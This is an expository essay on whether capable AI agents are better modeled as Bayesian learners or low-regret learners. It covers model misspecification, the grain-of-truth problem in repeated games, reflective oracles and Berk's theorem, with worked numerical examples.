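# Model Misspecification as an Argument for Regret-Based Models of Capable Agents

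## Priors, regret and the argument from misspecification

In decision theory and machine learning, an agent is a system that receives observations, takes actions and collects a reward, a number that depends on its actions and its environment. Researchers have two standard mathematical models of an agent that must learn how its environment works. In the Bayesian model, the agent assigns probabilities to a set of possible environments, revises them as observations come in, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. In the other model, common among computer scientists who study repeated decisions, the agent has low regret, meaning that over time it collects nearly as much reward as the best strategy in some stated set would have. The two traditions have had little contact. Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025), in *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, call the work on learning in asset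 markets "almost entirely disjoint", with economists studying Bayesian learners and computer scientists studying regret.

Both models come with theorems about how well the agent will do. The Bayesian theorems usually assume that the true environment was among the possibilities the agent considered from the start. Some researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, think no real-world agent can meet that assumption. The most sustained case comes from Vanessa Kosoy, research lead at the group CORAL, whose "learning-theoretic agenda" aims at a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents. Some people conclude that a very capable AI is better thought of as an agent with low regret. The argument for that conclusion has several steps, some much better supported than others.

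### The Bayesian agent

A Bayesian agent starts with a hypothesis class, the set of environments it considers possible. Each hypothesis is a complete description, in the sense that it fixes a probability for every next observation given everything the agent has seen and done so far. The prior is the probability distribution over the class that the agent has before any evidence. After data D, Bayes' rule turns the prior P(h) into the posterior P(h | D):

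P(h | D) = P(h) · P(D | h) / Σ P(g) · P(D | g)

The sum runs over every hypothesis g in the class. The agent then chooses the course of action with the highest expected utility under the posterior. In most of this work, utility is total reward.

Suppose the class holds two coins, one fair and one that lands heads 80% of the time, each with prior probability one half. Someone offers a bet that pays 1 on heads and loses 2 on tails. The agent's probability of heads is 0.65, so the bet has an expected value of −0.05 and the agent declines. It then sees three flips, all heads. The biased coin had a 0.512 chance of producing them and the fair coin 0.125, so the posterior on the biased coin rises to about 0.80 and the probability of heads to 0.74. The same bet now has an expected value of about 0.22, and the agent accepts.

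All of this works if one of the two coins is the real one. Learning theorists call a problem realizable when the true environment belongs to the hypothesis class, and a prior has a grain of truth when it gives the true environment positive probability, however small. (If the class is a continuum, such as every possible bias of a coin, no single member has positive probability, and the usual substitute is to require some weight on every neighborhood of the truth.) Brittany Gelb, in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, cites a theorem of Blackwell and Dubins showing that, given a grain of truth, the agent's predictions converge to the true probabilities. The convergence covers only what happens under the course of action the agent follows, so the agent can stay wrong indefinitely about what would have happened otherwise.

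A misspecified prior gives the true environment zero probability, and because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, no evidence can raise that probability. How much harm this does depends on the environment, as two examples from Gelb show. In both, an agent believes it is watching a coin with a fixed but unknown bias, and starts with a uniform prior over the biases. After n flips with k heads, its probability of heads on the next flip is (k + 1)/(n + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession. If the flips in fact alternate between heads and tails, the agent never notices the pattern, but its forecast settles at one half, and no fixed bias would do better. If the outcomes instead come in blocks that double in length (one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on), the forecast never settles. At the end of each long block, the agent assigns a probability of about two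 thirds to the outcome that filled it, which won't occur at all in the next block.

Statisticians measure how wrong a model is with the KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler), the expected log-ratio between the true probabilities P and the model's probabilities Q:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log [P(x) / Q(x)]

It is zero only when the two agree. For the alternating flips, the true process gives probability 1 to whatever comes next. A fair-coin model is therefore off by 1 bit per flip, using base-2 logarithms, and the 80% coin is further off, by about 1.32 bits per flip on average.

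### The no-regret learner

Regret requires no hypothesis about the environment. It does require a comparator class, the strategies against which somebody measures the agent. Write rₜ(c) for the reward that strategy c would have earned in round t, and rₜ(aₜ) for the reward that the agent got from its action aₜ. For a comparator class C, regret after T rounds is

R(T) = [max over c in C of Σ rₜ(c)] − Σ rₜ(aₜ)

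with both sums running from round 1 to round T.

Suppose a commuter chooses every morning between the train and the bus, scoring 1 for arriving on time and 0 for arriving late. Over 100 days the commuter is on time 52 times. Taking the train every day would have meant being on time 60 times, and taking the bus 45. The regret against the comparator class "always train, always bus" is 60 − 52 = 8, or 0.08 a day. Now add a third strategy to the class, train in dry weather and bus in rain, and suppose it would have been on time 80 times. The regret rises to 28 although the commuter's record has not changed, so a regret figure means little unless the comparator class is stated.

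A no-regret learner's total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, so its average regret per round goes to zero. The name is a bit misleading, since total regret may keep rising forever. If total regret grows like the square root of T, it is 10 after 100 rounds and 100 after 10,000, while the average falls from 0.1 to 0.01. If it grows linearly, the average does not go to zero, and the agent keeps incurring regret from the same failure to learn.

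This model is appealing because its best theorems don't depend on how the rewards are generated. Easley and colleagues note that the computer science literature makes no assumption about this process, which an adversary might even control. A regret bound that holds without assuming the true environment is in the hypothesis class is an agnostic guarantee. However, people use "low regret" for comparator classes ranging from a single fixed action, repeated every round, to the best policy anyone could follow with full knowledge of the environment. The formula also treats the rewards of untaken options as fixed, which is harmless for a commuter but much less so for an agent whose rivals react to its actions.

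### Modeling a capable AI in one way or the other

Modeling an AI system as Bayesian, or as a low-regret agent, means making a claim about its behavior, which can be true even if Bayes' rule appears nowhere in its code. An analyst using the Bayesian model tries to infer a prior and a utility function, then computes what an agent with those would do. This can predict quite exactly which bet the system accepts or which experiment it runs before committing itself. The analyst can also use the convergence theorems to state what people can rely on the system to achieve.

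An analyst who works with regret can make very few exact predictions, because many different behaviors have low regret. The analyst can still predict that the system, whatever its internal workings, will not perform much worse than the comparators for long.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) define a capable agent in this style in *General agents contain world models*. For every goal up to a certain complexity, measured by the number of sub-goals the agent must reach in sequence, its probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible policy. If δ is 0.1 and the best policy would succeed 80% of the time, the agent must succeed at least 72% of the time. They assume nothing about the agent's training or architecture. They do assume an environment much simpler than the real world: it is finite, its rules don't change, and the agent can get from any state to any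 other, so no mistake is permanent.

The two models of agents overlap more than they appear to. In the market that Easley and colleagues study, a Bayesian whose prior covers finitely many models, including the right one, has expected regret that never exceeds a constant. The dispute is over what to say about an agent whose prior excludes the right model.

### Four premises

The argument from misspecification runs as follows.

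1. Capable AI acts in environments that lie outside any prior it could compute with.
2. A Bayesian agent's guarantees lapse in such environments, and its behavior there can be poor.
3. Regret guarantees do not need the true environment to be in the hypothesis class.
4. The better model of a capable agent is the one whose guarantees survive in the environments that the agent actually meets.

If all four hold, people who want to reason about capable AI should model it as an agent with low regret.

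Premise 1 is mainly a point about computation. To use a hypothesis, an agent has to compute its predictions, so the hypotheses must take less computation than the agent itself. But the world contains the agent, along with other agents that may be just as complicated. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Kosoy described Bayesian agents as having "a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity", since every hypothesis they can use has low complexity and the probabilities have to add up to one. Unlimited computing power would not remove the problem. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealized agent, has every computable environment in its prior but is itself uncomputable, so a world containing a second AIXI falls outside the class. There are theorems about when a grain of truth is possible for agents that try to model one another.

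An agent might have the truth in its class, as a short and correct description of physics, and still be unable to use it. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant consider this case in *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems that arise when an agent is part of the world it reasons about. Such an agent could be certain which universe it is in and still be unable to derive most of what follows from that description. Bayes' rule requires P(D | h), the probability of the data under the hypothesis, and an agent that cannot compute this probability cannot tell how much credit the hypothesis deserves.

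The two halves of premise 2 differ in strength. The claim that the guarantees lapse is almost a matter of logic, because the proofs use the assumption that premise 1 removes. (Some results survive if the environment settles into a stable statistical pattern, which Kosoy thinks unrealistic.) The claim that behavior can be poor is about possibility, and the doubling blocks are enough to establish it. Demski and Garrabrant list worse problems than a bad forecast: the posterior can oscillate forever, estimates of an average can be arbitrarily far off, and the agent may fail to identify which events cause which. In the alternating coin example, though, a misspecified agent does about as well as its class allows. The premise doesn't establish how often real cases resemble the blocks rather than the alternation.

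Premise 3 is well supported for prediction and for repeated choices in which one round does not affect the next. It is less well supported for reinforcement learning, where actions change the situations the agent faces later. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), Kosoy and Alex Appel, who posts as Diffractor, complained that the classical theory has few results for reinforcement learning when the truth is outside the class. In her 2023 restatement of the agenda, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy still described that setting as much less understood. This gap is awkward because capable agents are in that setting.

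The form of bound that Kosoy would like to see there allows regret up to the sum of two terms, one that grows more slowly than time and one proportional to time multiplied by the distance between the true environment and the hypothesis class. Such a bound weakens gradually as that distance grows, whereas a theorem that assumes realizability gives no guarantee when the true environment is outside the class. But unless the distance is zero, the bound permits linear regret, so an agent that satisfies it need not be a no-regret learner.

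Premise 4 is a judgment about what a model is for, and no theorem could settle it. It also assumes that capable agents perform well in the actual world, reliably enough to need explaining. Kosoy's reasons for wanting guarantees that hold in each environment bear most directly on this premise. A Bayes-optimal agent does well on average across a large ensemble of possible universes, but people observe only one universe, which is not even in the ensemble, so it is unclear why that average should matter here. She also notes that evolution selected humans for gathering berries and running away from lions, yet they can write code and design rockets. She says this "hints" at some general property of intelligence that carries over to unfamiliar environments. That wording seems about right, since evolution may simply have found a prior that suits this universe. An analyst who mainly wants to predict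 a system's next move has less reason to accept premise 4 than one who wants to know what the system will achieve.

### Who has made the argument, and the replies

Kosoy first described the agenda in 2018, and most of the material for the first three premises is hers. But she wants to repair the Bayesian picture rather than discard it. Infra-Bayesianism, which she developed with Appel, is a third option that keeps a prior but makes each hypothesis a convex set of probability distributions, so that it can describe some features of the world and leave the rest open. The agent judges a course of action by its worst expected result within the set. Kosoy still wants regret bounds, in a form adapted to these sets. She also accepts maximizing expected utility as a starting point, and lists it in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* under the heading "Nonproblem".

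Another objection to Bayesian theory, that it assumes an agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, has also led to performance-based standards. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) consider a choice between 0.6 for certain and a payment equal to the 10^100th binary digit of π. Bayesian theory recommends computing the digit and choosing accordingly, which doesn't help an agent that can't compute it. Taking the 0.6 seems rational, and they wanted a theory in which it is. In their theory, each hypothesis recommends an option and gives an estimate of the reward. The agent must keep testing any hypothesis whose estimates continue to exceed its own, and may reject it only if the rewards on those tests fall short of the hypothesis's estimates by an ever-growing total. The agent must also not overestimate its own rewards on average. The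 hypothesis class might be everything computable within some time limit, and the theory does not assume that any hypothesis in it describes the world. This standard is related to low regret but differs in detail, because the theory does not define the rewards that unchosen options would have given. It also covers only agents that care about the reward of the present decision.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) had made a similar move for beliefs. It replaced the classical requirement that no betting strategy can exploit a reasoner with the requirement that no efficiently computable strategy can.

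Machine learning theorists now commonly define competence in terms of regret, for reasons that have little to do with misspecification. Richens and colleagues chose their definition partly because current AI systems do not satisfy the axioms behind expected utility. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) places their result in a line of work on what a competent agent must have learned about its environment, going back to Conant and Ashby's 1970 theorem that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Premise 4 may therefore have support that does not depend on premises 1 and 2.

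There are several replies to this argument. Demski and Garrabrant point out that Bayesian prediction also has a guarantee that holds when every hypothesis in the class is false, since its loss stays within a fixed amount of that of any hypothesis in the class. Regret guarantees have conditions too, and they fail where one wrong action does permanent damage. Easley and colleagues prove that a Bayesian whose prior gives the truth positive probability drives no-regret learners out of a market, so low regret may be too weak a standard for success. A critic can also suspect that choosing a comparator class amounts to choosing a prior. Economists and statisticians who work with sets of probabilities offer ways to make Bayesian choice robust without abandoning it. It is also an open empirical question whether the AI systems people build behave like either kind of agent.

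## Why the true environment falls outside a tractable prior

Premise 1 holds that capable AI acts in environments outside any prior it could compute with. There are three separate reasons to believe this. Simulating the world takes more computation than any agent in it can perform, the agent is part of the world it has to model, and the world contains other agents that are also learning. The first two are short arguments about computation. Decades of theorems support the third, including some that seem at first to refute it.

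### The size of the world

A Bayesian agent has to compute its hypotheses' predictions, so none of them can take more computation than the agent itself. Gelb calls this limit irreflexivity in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*. An agent that holds a thousand hypotheses and can perform a billion operations between observations can spend an average of a million operations on each hypothesis. An AI's computer is a tiny part of the physical world, so an exact simulation of that world can't be one of the AI's hypotheses.

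An agent also cannot avoid this problem by giving a little weight to everything. Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, gives a short proof that every rule for forecasting whether an opponent will go left or right fails against some opponent. For any such rule, Bayesian or not, there is a well-defined opponent who goes left whenever the rule puts the probability of left at one half or less, and goes right otherwise. The forecast is then off by at least one half in every round.

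These arguments rule out less than they seem to. A program that plays a board game against a simple, fixed opponent may well have the true environment in its class, so premise 1 has to be about agents acting in the wider world. The argument from size also excludes only the exact truth. A hypothesis that takes little compute can treat whatever it does not compute as chance, as a model of a coin flip does with air currents, and this works well if the ignored details behave like noise. Nothing in physics singles out the sequence of events that would defeat a particular forecaster, though an opponent who can work out the forecasts might produce it on purpose.

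### The agent inside the world

An AI runs on hardware, and people or the AI itself can alter that hardware and the code on it. A complete hypothesis about the environment therefore has to include the agent. But simulating a world that contains the agent and anything else takes at least as much computation as running the agent, so irreflexivity excludes that hypothesis from the agent's prior.

An agent can contain a description of itself, since a standard theorem of computability theory shows that a program can hold its own complete source code. But if the program runs that code to predict its own next action, the simulated copy starts simulating a further copy, and the process never ends. Even if the program somehow obtained a definite forecast of its action, it could make the forecast wrong by doing the opposite.

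Gelb applies this to a pair of agents. If Omega, a powerful predictor, has a perfect model of Bob, then Bob can't have a perfect model of Omega, because that model would include a perfect model of Bob himself. The same difficulty arises with only one agent when an AI is deciding whether to rewrite its own code. It has to predict what the rewritten version would do, and its model of itself cannot be exact.

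The leftover error can be harmless noise, as with the coin, but this is least likely when the part of the world the agent can't compute is another agent that is predicting the first.

### Other learners and the grain of truth

Game theorists study this case with repeated games, in which the same players face the same choice repeatedly and see what the others did each time. A strategy gives the probabilities of a player's next action after every possible history. A best response is a strategy that maximizes a player's expected payoff given its beliefs about the others, with later payoffs usually discounted. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best response to the strategies the others are actually using. To each player, the opponent's strategy is the unknown environment, and a prior is a probability distribution over the opponent's possible strategies.

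*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) proves the classic positive result. Each player knows its own payoffs, has private beliefs about the opponent, and plays a best response to those beliefs. If each player's prior has a grain of truth about the opponent's actual strategy, both players eventually predict the course of the game accurately, and their play comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium. The players need not share a prior.

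A grain of truth is harder to guarantee than it sounds, because the opponent's real strategy is itself a best response to a prior. For the theorem to apply to two Bayesians, each prior has to cover strategies that are best responses to priors of much the same kind. The grain of truth problem is to find a reasonably large class of strategies for which this works.

Small classes of strategies that contain their own best responses are easy to find. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, describe one for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which defecting always gives a higher payoff in a single round but both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The class contains every strategy of the form "cooperate until round t or until the opponent defects, then defect forever", including the one that defects only after the opponent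 does. A Bayesian who is sure of facing one of these will cooperate until the risk of an imminent defection gets too high, and then defect forever. This strategy has the same form, so it is also in the class. But if tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, is added to the class, the best response is no longer in it.

Matching pennies shows how a best response can fall outside the opponent's prior. Each round, both players show heads or tails. Player 1 wins a point from player 2 if the faces match and loses one if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both to flip a fair coin every round. In an example of Nachbar's, each player is sure that the other is using one of three strategies: always heads, always tails, or a fair coin in every round. Suppose each strategy has a prior probability of one third.

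If player 2 opens with heads, player 1 can rule out "always tails". The posterior is two thirds on "always heads" and one third on the coin, so the probability of heads in the next round is 5/6, and player 1 should show heads. Each player's best response thus allows any opening move. After that, player 1 copies player 2's first move forever, while player 2 shows the opposite of player 1's first move forever. Neither strategy is in the class, because each depends on what the opponent did.

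Suppose both players use these strategies and both open with heads. From the second round on, player 1 shows heads, player 2 shows tails, and player 2 wins every time. Player 1 has seen a head followed by a tail, which rules out both constant strategies, so it is now certain that player 2 is flipping a fair coin. Every action is equally good against a fair coin, so player 1 could switch to tails, but its beliefs give it no reason to, even after a thousand straight losses.

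### Why a larger class does not help

Adding the missing strategies to the prior changes the best response, and the new best response may also fall outside the prior. Nachbar proved that for a wide range of strategy classes, adding strategies never solves this problem.

His theorem concerns neutral classes of strategies, which are roughly those defined without building in the game's solution. A neutral class does not depend on the payoffs and treats the players and their actions alike. If it contains a strategy, it also contains trivial variants, such as the same strategy with heads and tails swapped. For every strategy that randomizes, it contains a deterministic one that takes only actions the randomizing strategy might have taken. Typical examples are classes defined by a limit on complexity, such as all strategies with a memory of at most ten rounds, or all strategies that a finite program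 can carry out. An AI designer would naturally choose such classes too.

The proof is easiest to see in matching pennies. If player 1 uses a deterministic strategy s, player 2 could use a strategy that predicts each move of s and shows the other face. Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, calls this an "evil twin" of s. Against it, s loses every round, whereas flipping a coin would break even on average. If player 1's prior allowed it to learn to predict the evil twin, player 1 would abandon s. So s can be a best response only if player 1's prior effectively excludes the twin. But the twin is just s with the faces swapped, so any neutral class that contains s also contains the twin. Randomizing doesn't help, because if a randomizing strategy is a best response, so is every deterministic strategy it mixes over.

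Either the players can't learn to predict every strategy in the class, or their best responses lie outside it. This holds for matching pennies, rock-paper-scissors and some other games, however patient the players are. For other games in which neither player has a weakly dominant strategy, meaning one that is never worse than any alternative, it holds if the players are impatient enough. The 2003 paper extends the result to players who randomize and play nearly best responses.

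Nachbar's result is close to a proof of premise 1 for the case where the environment contains other learners. In his summary, each player picks a strategy that the opponent was certain would not be played. He describes a player with such beliefs as certain of being "more sophisticated than his opponent", which can't be true of both players.

Nachbar says only that prediction may fail, not that it must, and a prior that excludes the opponent's strategy may still forecast its moves tolerably well. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, replies that players only need to be able to learn optimal play, rather than every strategy in the class. Players can meet this weaker requirement in many of the games Nachbar's theorem covers, including coordination games, where they gain by matching each other. The theorem matters most in games where one player succeeds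 only if the other fails.

### An impossibility result without priors

Nachbar's theorem does not rule out that some strange, non-neutral prior would work. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, proved a result that holds for every prior and every other way of forecasting from observed actions. Their result applies to a slightly different game, matching pennies with a small random amount added to each payoff before play starts, in which each player learns only its own payoffs.

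Their argument is simplest for players who care only about the current round. Suppose both forecast well. If player 1 were sure to show heads, player 2 would foresee it and show tails, player 1 would foresee that and show tails instead, and so on. No pair of definite actions is stable, so at least one player must be about to randomize. But a rational player randomizes only if its two actions have exactly the same expected payoff. If player 2 thinks that player 1 will show heads with probability 0.127, for example, then player 2's payoffs must satisfy

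0.127 · u(H,H) + 0.873 · u(T,H) = 0.127 · u(H,T) + 0.873 · u(T,T)

where u(H,T) is player 2's payoff when player 1 shows heads and player 2 shows tails. Payoffs drawn from a continuous range satisfy any given equation of this kind with probability zero. A forecast depends only on the history so far, and there are finitely many histories of each length, so the chance that the payoffs ever satisfy one of these equations is still zero. With probability one, then, nobody ever randomizes, and in every round at least one player's forecast is badly wrong.

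Patient players are harder to analyze because they compare whole plans rather than single actions. Foster and Young show that if such players did learn to predict each other, both would eventually have to randomize for many rounds in a row, and that this also has probability zero. For almost all payoffs, at least one player's average squared forecasting error never goes to zero.

The result applies to any learner who forecasts the opponent's behavior and then optimizes exactly, so it isn't an argument against Bayesians in particular. It also depends heavily on the optimization being exact, because a player who ignored payoff differences of a millionth of a point could randomize.

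### The universal prior

If ordinary classes are too small, one might go straight to the largest class that still has a sensible prior. Ray Solomonoff's universal prior covers everything computable. It gives a hypothesis h the weight

w(h) = 2^(−K(h))

where K(h) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces h on some fixed universal computer. A hypothesis that takes 10 bits to write down gets a weight of about one in a thousand, and one that takes 20 bits gets about one in a million. Every computable environment has a grain of truth under this prior, however much computation it takes to run. If the universe is computable, that disposes of the argument from size, at least for an agent with infinite computing power.

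A prior that gives every computable sequence of bits a grain of truth doesn't answer the argument from other learners, because a predictor that uses it is not itself computable. To see why, suppose that such a predictor were computable. For each computable sequence, the probability it assigned to the first n bits would stay above some positive constant however large n became. We can build a sequence by running the predictor at each step and writing down whichever bit it assigns the lower probability, or either bit if there is a tie. This sequence is computable because the predictor is. But the predictor gives its first n bits a probability of at most 2^(−n), which eventually falls below any positive constant. This contradicts the assumption, so no computable predictor gives every computable sequence a grain of truth.

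This construction, which is Nachbar's contrary opponent again, explains why AIXI, which plans with a prior like Solomonoff's, can't include a second AIXI in its class of environments. Expanding the class to everything that a program can approximate from below doesn't fix this, because the optimal policies become even harder to compute. Leike and colleagues remark that a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment, and two agents can't each be more powerful than the other.

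### Reflective oracles

Leike and colleagues found a large class that does contain its own Bayes-optimal policies. Their main tool is the reflective oracle, which Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015. In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that programs can consult. This one takes a program, an input and a number p, and reports whether the program outputs 1 on that input with probability greater than p. The program may consult the same oracle, so the oracle has to answer questions about programs whose behavior depends on its answers.

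This invites a paradox, because a program could ask the oracle whether it is more likely than not to output 1 and then do the opposite. Either definite answer would be wrong. A reflective oracle avoids the paradox because it may answer at random when the true probability equals the threshold p in the question. Here p is one half, and if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability one half, so the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

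With such an oracle, the class can close on itself.

1. The hypothesis class consists of every environment that a program with coin flips and access to the oracle can produce. If a program sometimes fails to halt, the oracle assigns the missing probability to one output or another.
2. The Bayesian mixture over this class is something that a program with the oracle can compute, so the mixture belongs to the class.
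3. To choose between actions a and b, with values V(a) and V(b) between 0 and 1, the agent constructs a program that outputs 1 with probability (V(a) − V(b) + 1)/2. It then asks the oracle whether this is more than one half. If a is worth 0.7 and b is worth 0.4, the probability is 0.65 and the agent takes a. In a tie the oracle may answer at random, which does no harm because both actions are equally good.

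The agent is therefore a program with access to the oracle, and an environment that contains such agents is in the class. Every such agent's prior has a grain of truth in worlds that contain others like it.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) explains how this is compatible with the impossibility theorems. The class isn't neutral in Nachbar's sense, because it contains randomizing policies with no deterministic counterpart in the class. Foster and Young's theorem needs payoffs that can be any real number, while payoffs here must be computable, and computable numbers have total probability zero under a continuous distribution. The oracle can also settle undetermined cases so that two actions in matching pennies have exactly equal value, which lets a rational player randomize.

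Wyeth and colleagues also fully prove the connection to Kalai and Lehrer, which the 2016 paper had asserted without a full proof. They show that in any computable repeated game whose rules the players know, Bayesian players with this kind of prior eventually play almost as they would in a Nash equilibrium.

Bayesian players who don't know the rules of their game can play badly even if their priors contain a grain of truth. Leike and colleagues describe two such players in matching pennies. Each has a prior on which departing from a certain routine would very probably mean zero reward forever. Player 1 keeps repeating heads, heads, tails and player 2 always shows heads, so player 1 wins two thirds of the rounds. Player 2 could do much better but never tries anything else, because its prior makes the risk look too great. Thompson sampling solves this problem. The agent draws one hypothesis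 at random from its posterior, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then draws again. This randomness makes it explore enough that, in any computable game, the probability that it is playing a nearly best response goes to one.

### What the construction costs

No computer can implement a reflective oracle. But Leike and colleagues proved that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, which means that a program can produce a series of guesses that converges to the right answer. The program searches through partial oracles that cover more and more questions, and backtracks whenever one turns out to be inconsistent. Whether a given program ever halts is also limit-computable. A second program can guess "no", run the first, and change its guess to "yes" if the first one stops. The guess is right in the end, but if it is still "no" after a billion steps, nobody can tell whether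 it will change. Similarly, a real machine could approximate the strategies in both papers, but there would be no general way to tell how far off it was at any particular moment.

The theorem also requires all the players to use the same reflective oracle, although many exist and they settle the undetermined cases differently. This second drawback matters more for whether agents could ever come to satisfy the theorem's conditions. Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a critical assumption and find it hard to justify, though they speculate that it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. Nachbar had argued that players who both optimize and predict must have coordinated a good deal before the game begins. Sharing an oracle looks like a very thorough form of that coordination, since it fixes in advance consistent answers to every question the players could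 ask about one another.

Self-prediction extends the method to agents that are part of the world they model. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) presents the most ambitious version, which drops the boundary between agent and environment. Each hypothesis describes a whole universe, including the agent, and the agent predicts its own actions along with its observations. The hypothesis class includes every computable universe, and the prior gives more weight to simpler ones. Reflective oracles again supply the grain of truth.

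As a result, the agent treats its own choices as evidence about what similar agents will do. The prior gives more weight to a universe with two similar agents than to one with two unrelated agents, because the first has a shorter description. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, the agent can cooperate because it expects the copy to do the same. Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents converge to a new kind of equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is nearly a best response to its beliefs about the universe, including itself. Because the construction relies on reflective oracles, these idealized agents are no more computable than the earlier ones.

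Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, know of this work and still call the grain of truth problem open. They want a class that is "general and natural" and that contains a learner with low regret against every strategy in it. Without one, if Alice's strategy is in the class then Bob's must be outside it, and at least one of them faces a problem that is not realizable. Elsewhere in the paper, they require a usable learner to run in polynomial time, which is far more demanding than limit-computability. Reflective oracles show that a grain of truth is logically possible for agents of equal power, but by that standard they don't supply a prior that any of those agents could compute with. Premise 1 is about priors that agents can compute with, so reflective oracles don't refute it.

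### Learning without simulating the truth

The argument so far assumes that an agent must be able to run a hypothesis to learn that it is true. A commenter on *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* questioned this with an example about graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. A clique is a set of points that are all joined to one another, and an independent set is a set of points with no lines between them. An unknown function assigns each graph a number, which the learner knows is either the size of the largest clique or the size of the largest independent set.

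Both quantities are very hard to compute for large graphs, and most computer scientists believe no efficient method exists. Yet a learner who can choose which graph to ask about needs only one question. In a graph of 100 points that are all joined to each other, the largest clique has 100 points and the largest independent set has 1, so an answer of 100 means the function measures cliques. The commenter concluded that the difficulty of learning must depend on the complexity of the class as a whole, rather than on how hard its individual members are to compute.

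Kosoy replied that this is true but mostly immaterial. She argued that, outside contrived examples, a class that is feasible to learn rarely contains hypotheses that are infeasible to evaluate. The objection would matter to premise 1 only if someone who didn't already know nearly everything about the universe could write down a feasibly learnable class containing an exact description of the real world. She finds that extremely implausible. People build learning algorithms because they don't know, or can't write down, most of what they want the algorithms to find out, so the class has to be very broad.

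The commenter is right that irreflexivity isn't a general law. Bayes' rule needs a hypothesis's probability only for the data that actually arrive, and a hypothesis may be easy to evaluate on those data but intractable on others. Kosoy's reply is a judgment about which classes people can construct, and no theorem backs it. But the learner in the example gains little. Even when it knows exactly which function it faces, one that measures cliques, it can't compute the answer for an arbitrary graph of several thousand points. If its rewards depend on such answers, it has to use a faster rule of thumb, which will sometimes be wrong.

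## What a Bayesian learner does when the truth is missing

Premise 2 holds that a Bayesian agent's guarantees no longer hold when the truth is outside its hypothesis class, and that its behavior can then be poor. The second claim depends on what the posterior does when every hypothesis is false. Statisticians have known since 1966 that in the simplest case, where each observation is an independent draw from one fixed distribution, the agent comes to believe whichever hypothesis has the least KL divergence from that distribution, whether or not that belief is useful to it.

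### Berk's theorem

Robert Berk proved the general result, under some technical conditions on the hypothesis class. For two hypotheses it takes only a few lines. By Bayes' rule, the posterior odds between hypotheses h and g after n observations satisfy

log [P(h | D) / P(g | D)] = log [P(h) / P(g)] + Σ log [h(xᵢ) / g(xᵢ)]

The first term on the right comes from the prior and never changes. The second is a sum of n independent terms, so by the law of large numbers its average approaches the expected value of log [h(x)/g(x)] under the true distribution P. This logarithm equals log [P(x)/g(x)] − log [P(x)/h(x)], so its expected value is KL(P‖g) − KL(P‖h). Leaving aside the prior and random fluctuations, the odds in favor of h after n observations are about

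exp(n · [KL(P‖g) − KL(P‖h)])

If h is nearer to the truth than g, these odds grow exponentially and the learner ends up certain of h, even if h is far from the truth.

### A good fit and a bad bet

Massari and Newton (2020), in *Learning and equilibrium in misspecified models*, give an example in which the nearer hypothesis is the worse one to act on. A coin lands heads 70% of the time. The learner considers two hypotheses, that the chance of heads is 0.45 and that it is 0.9, and earns a dollar for each toss it calls correctly. The divergences, in nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms), are

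KL(0.7‖0.45) = 0.7 · ln(0.7/0.45) + 0.3 · ln(0.3/0.55) ≈ 0.127

KL(0.7‖0.9) = 0.7 · ln(0.7/0.9) + 0.3 · ln(0.3/0.1) ≈ 0.154

The learner therefore becomes certain that the chance of heads is 0.45. Since that is below one half, it calls tails on every toss and is right 30% of the time. Calling heads every time would be right 70% of the time, so the learner averages 0.4 fewer correct calls per toss, and its regret against "always heads" grows linearly.

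Each head halves the odds of 0.45 against 0.9, because 0.45/0.9 is 0.5, and each tail multiplies them by 5.5, because 0.55/0.1 is 5.5. Seven heads and three tails multiply the odds by 5.5³/2⁷, or about 1.3, so more data slowly shift the learner toward 0.45 and make its bets worse. With equal priors, the chance that the posterior favors 0.9 is still nearly one in four after 1,000 tosses, but below 1% after 10,000.

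The 0.9 hypothesis fits badly because it gives tails a probability of only 0.1, and tails come up three times as often as that. But someone calling tosses only needs an estimate on the correct side of one half, and 0.9 is on that side. The learner could even match the true 0.7 chance of heads by keeping a weight of 5/9 on the 0.9 hypothesis and 4/9 on the other. The posterior drifts away from this mixture because the learner applies Bayes' rule as if a single hypothesis had generated every toss.

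How much misspecification harms the learner depends on how it is rewarded. Massari and Newton show that for a learner who divides a stake between heads and tails, and whose utility is the logarithm of the payout, the hypothesis nearest to the truth in KL divergence is also the most profitable. By this standard, the learner with the coin is doing as well as its hypothesis class allows. But most rewards are not logarithmic, and Bayes' rule compares hypotheses without using the reward.

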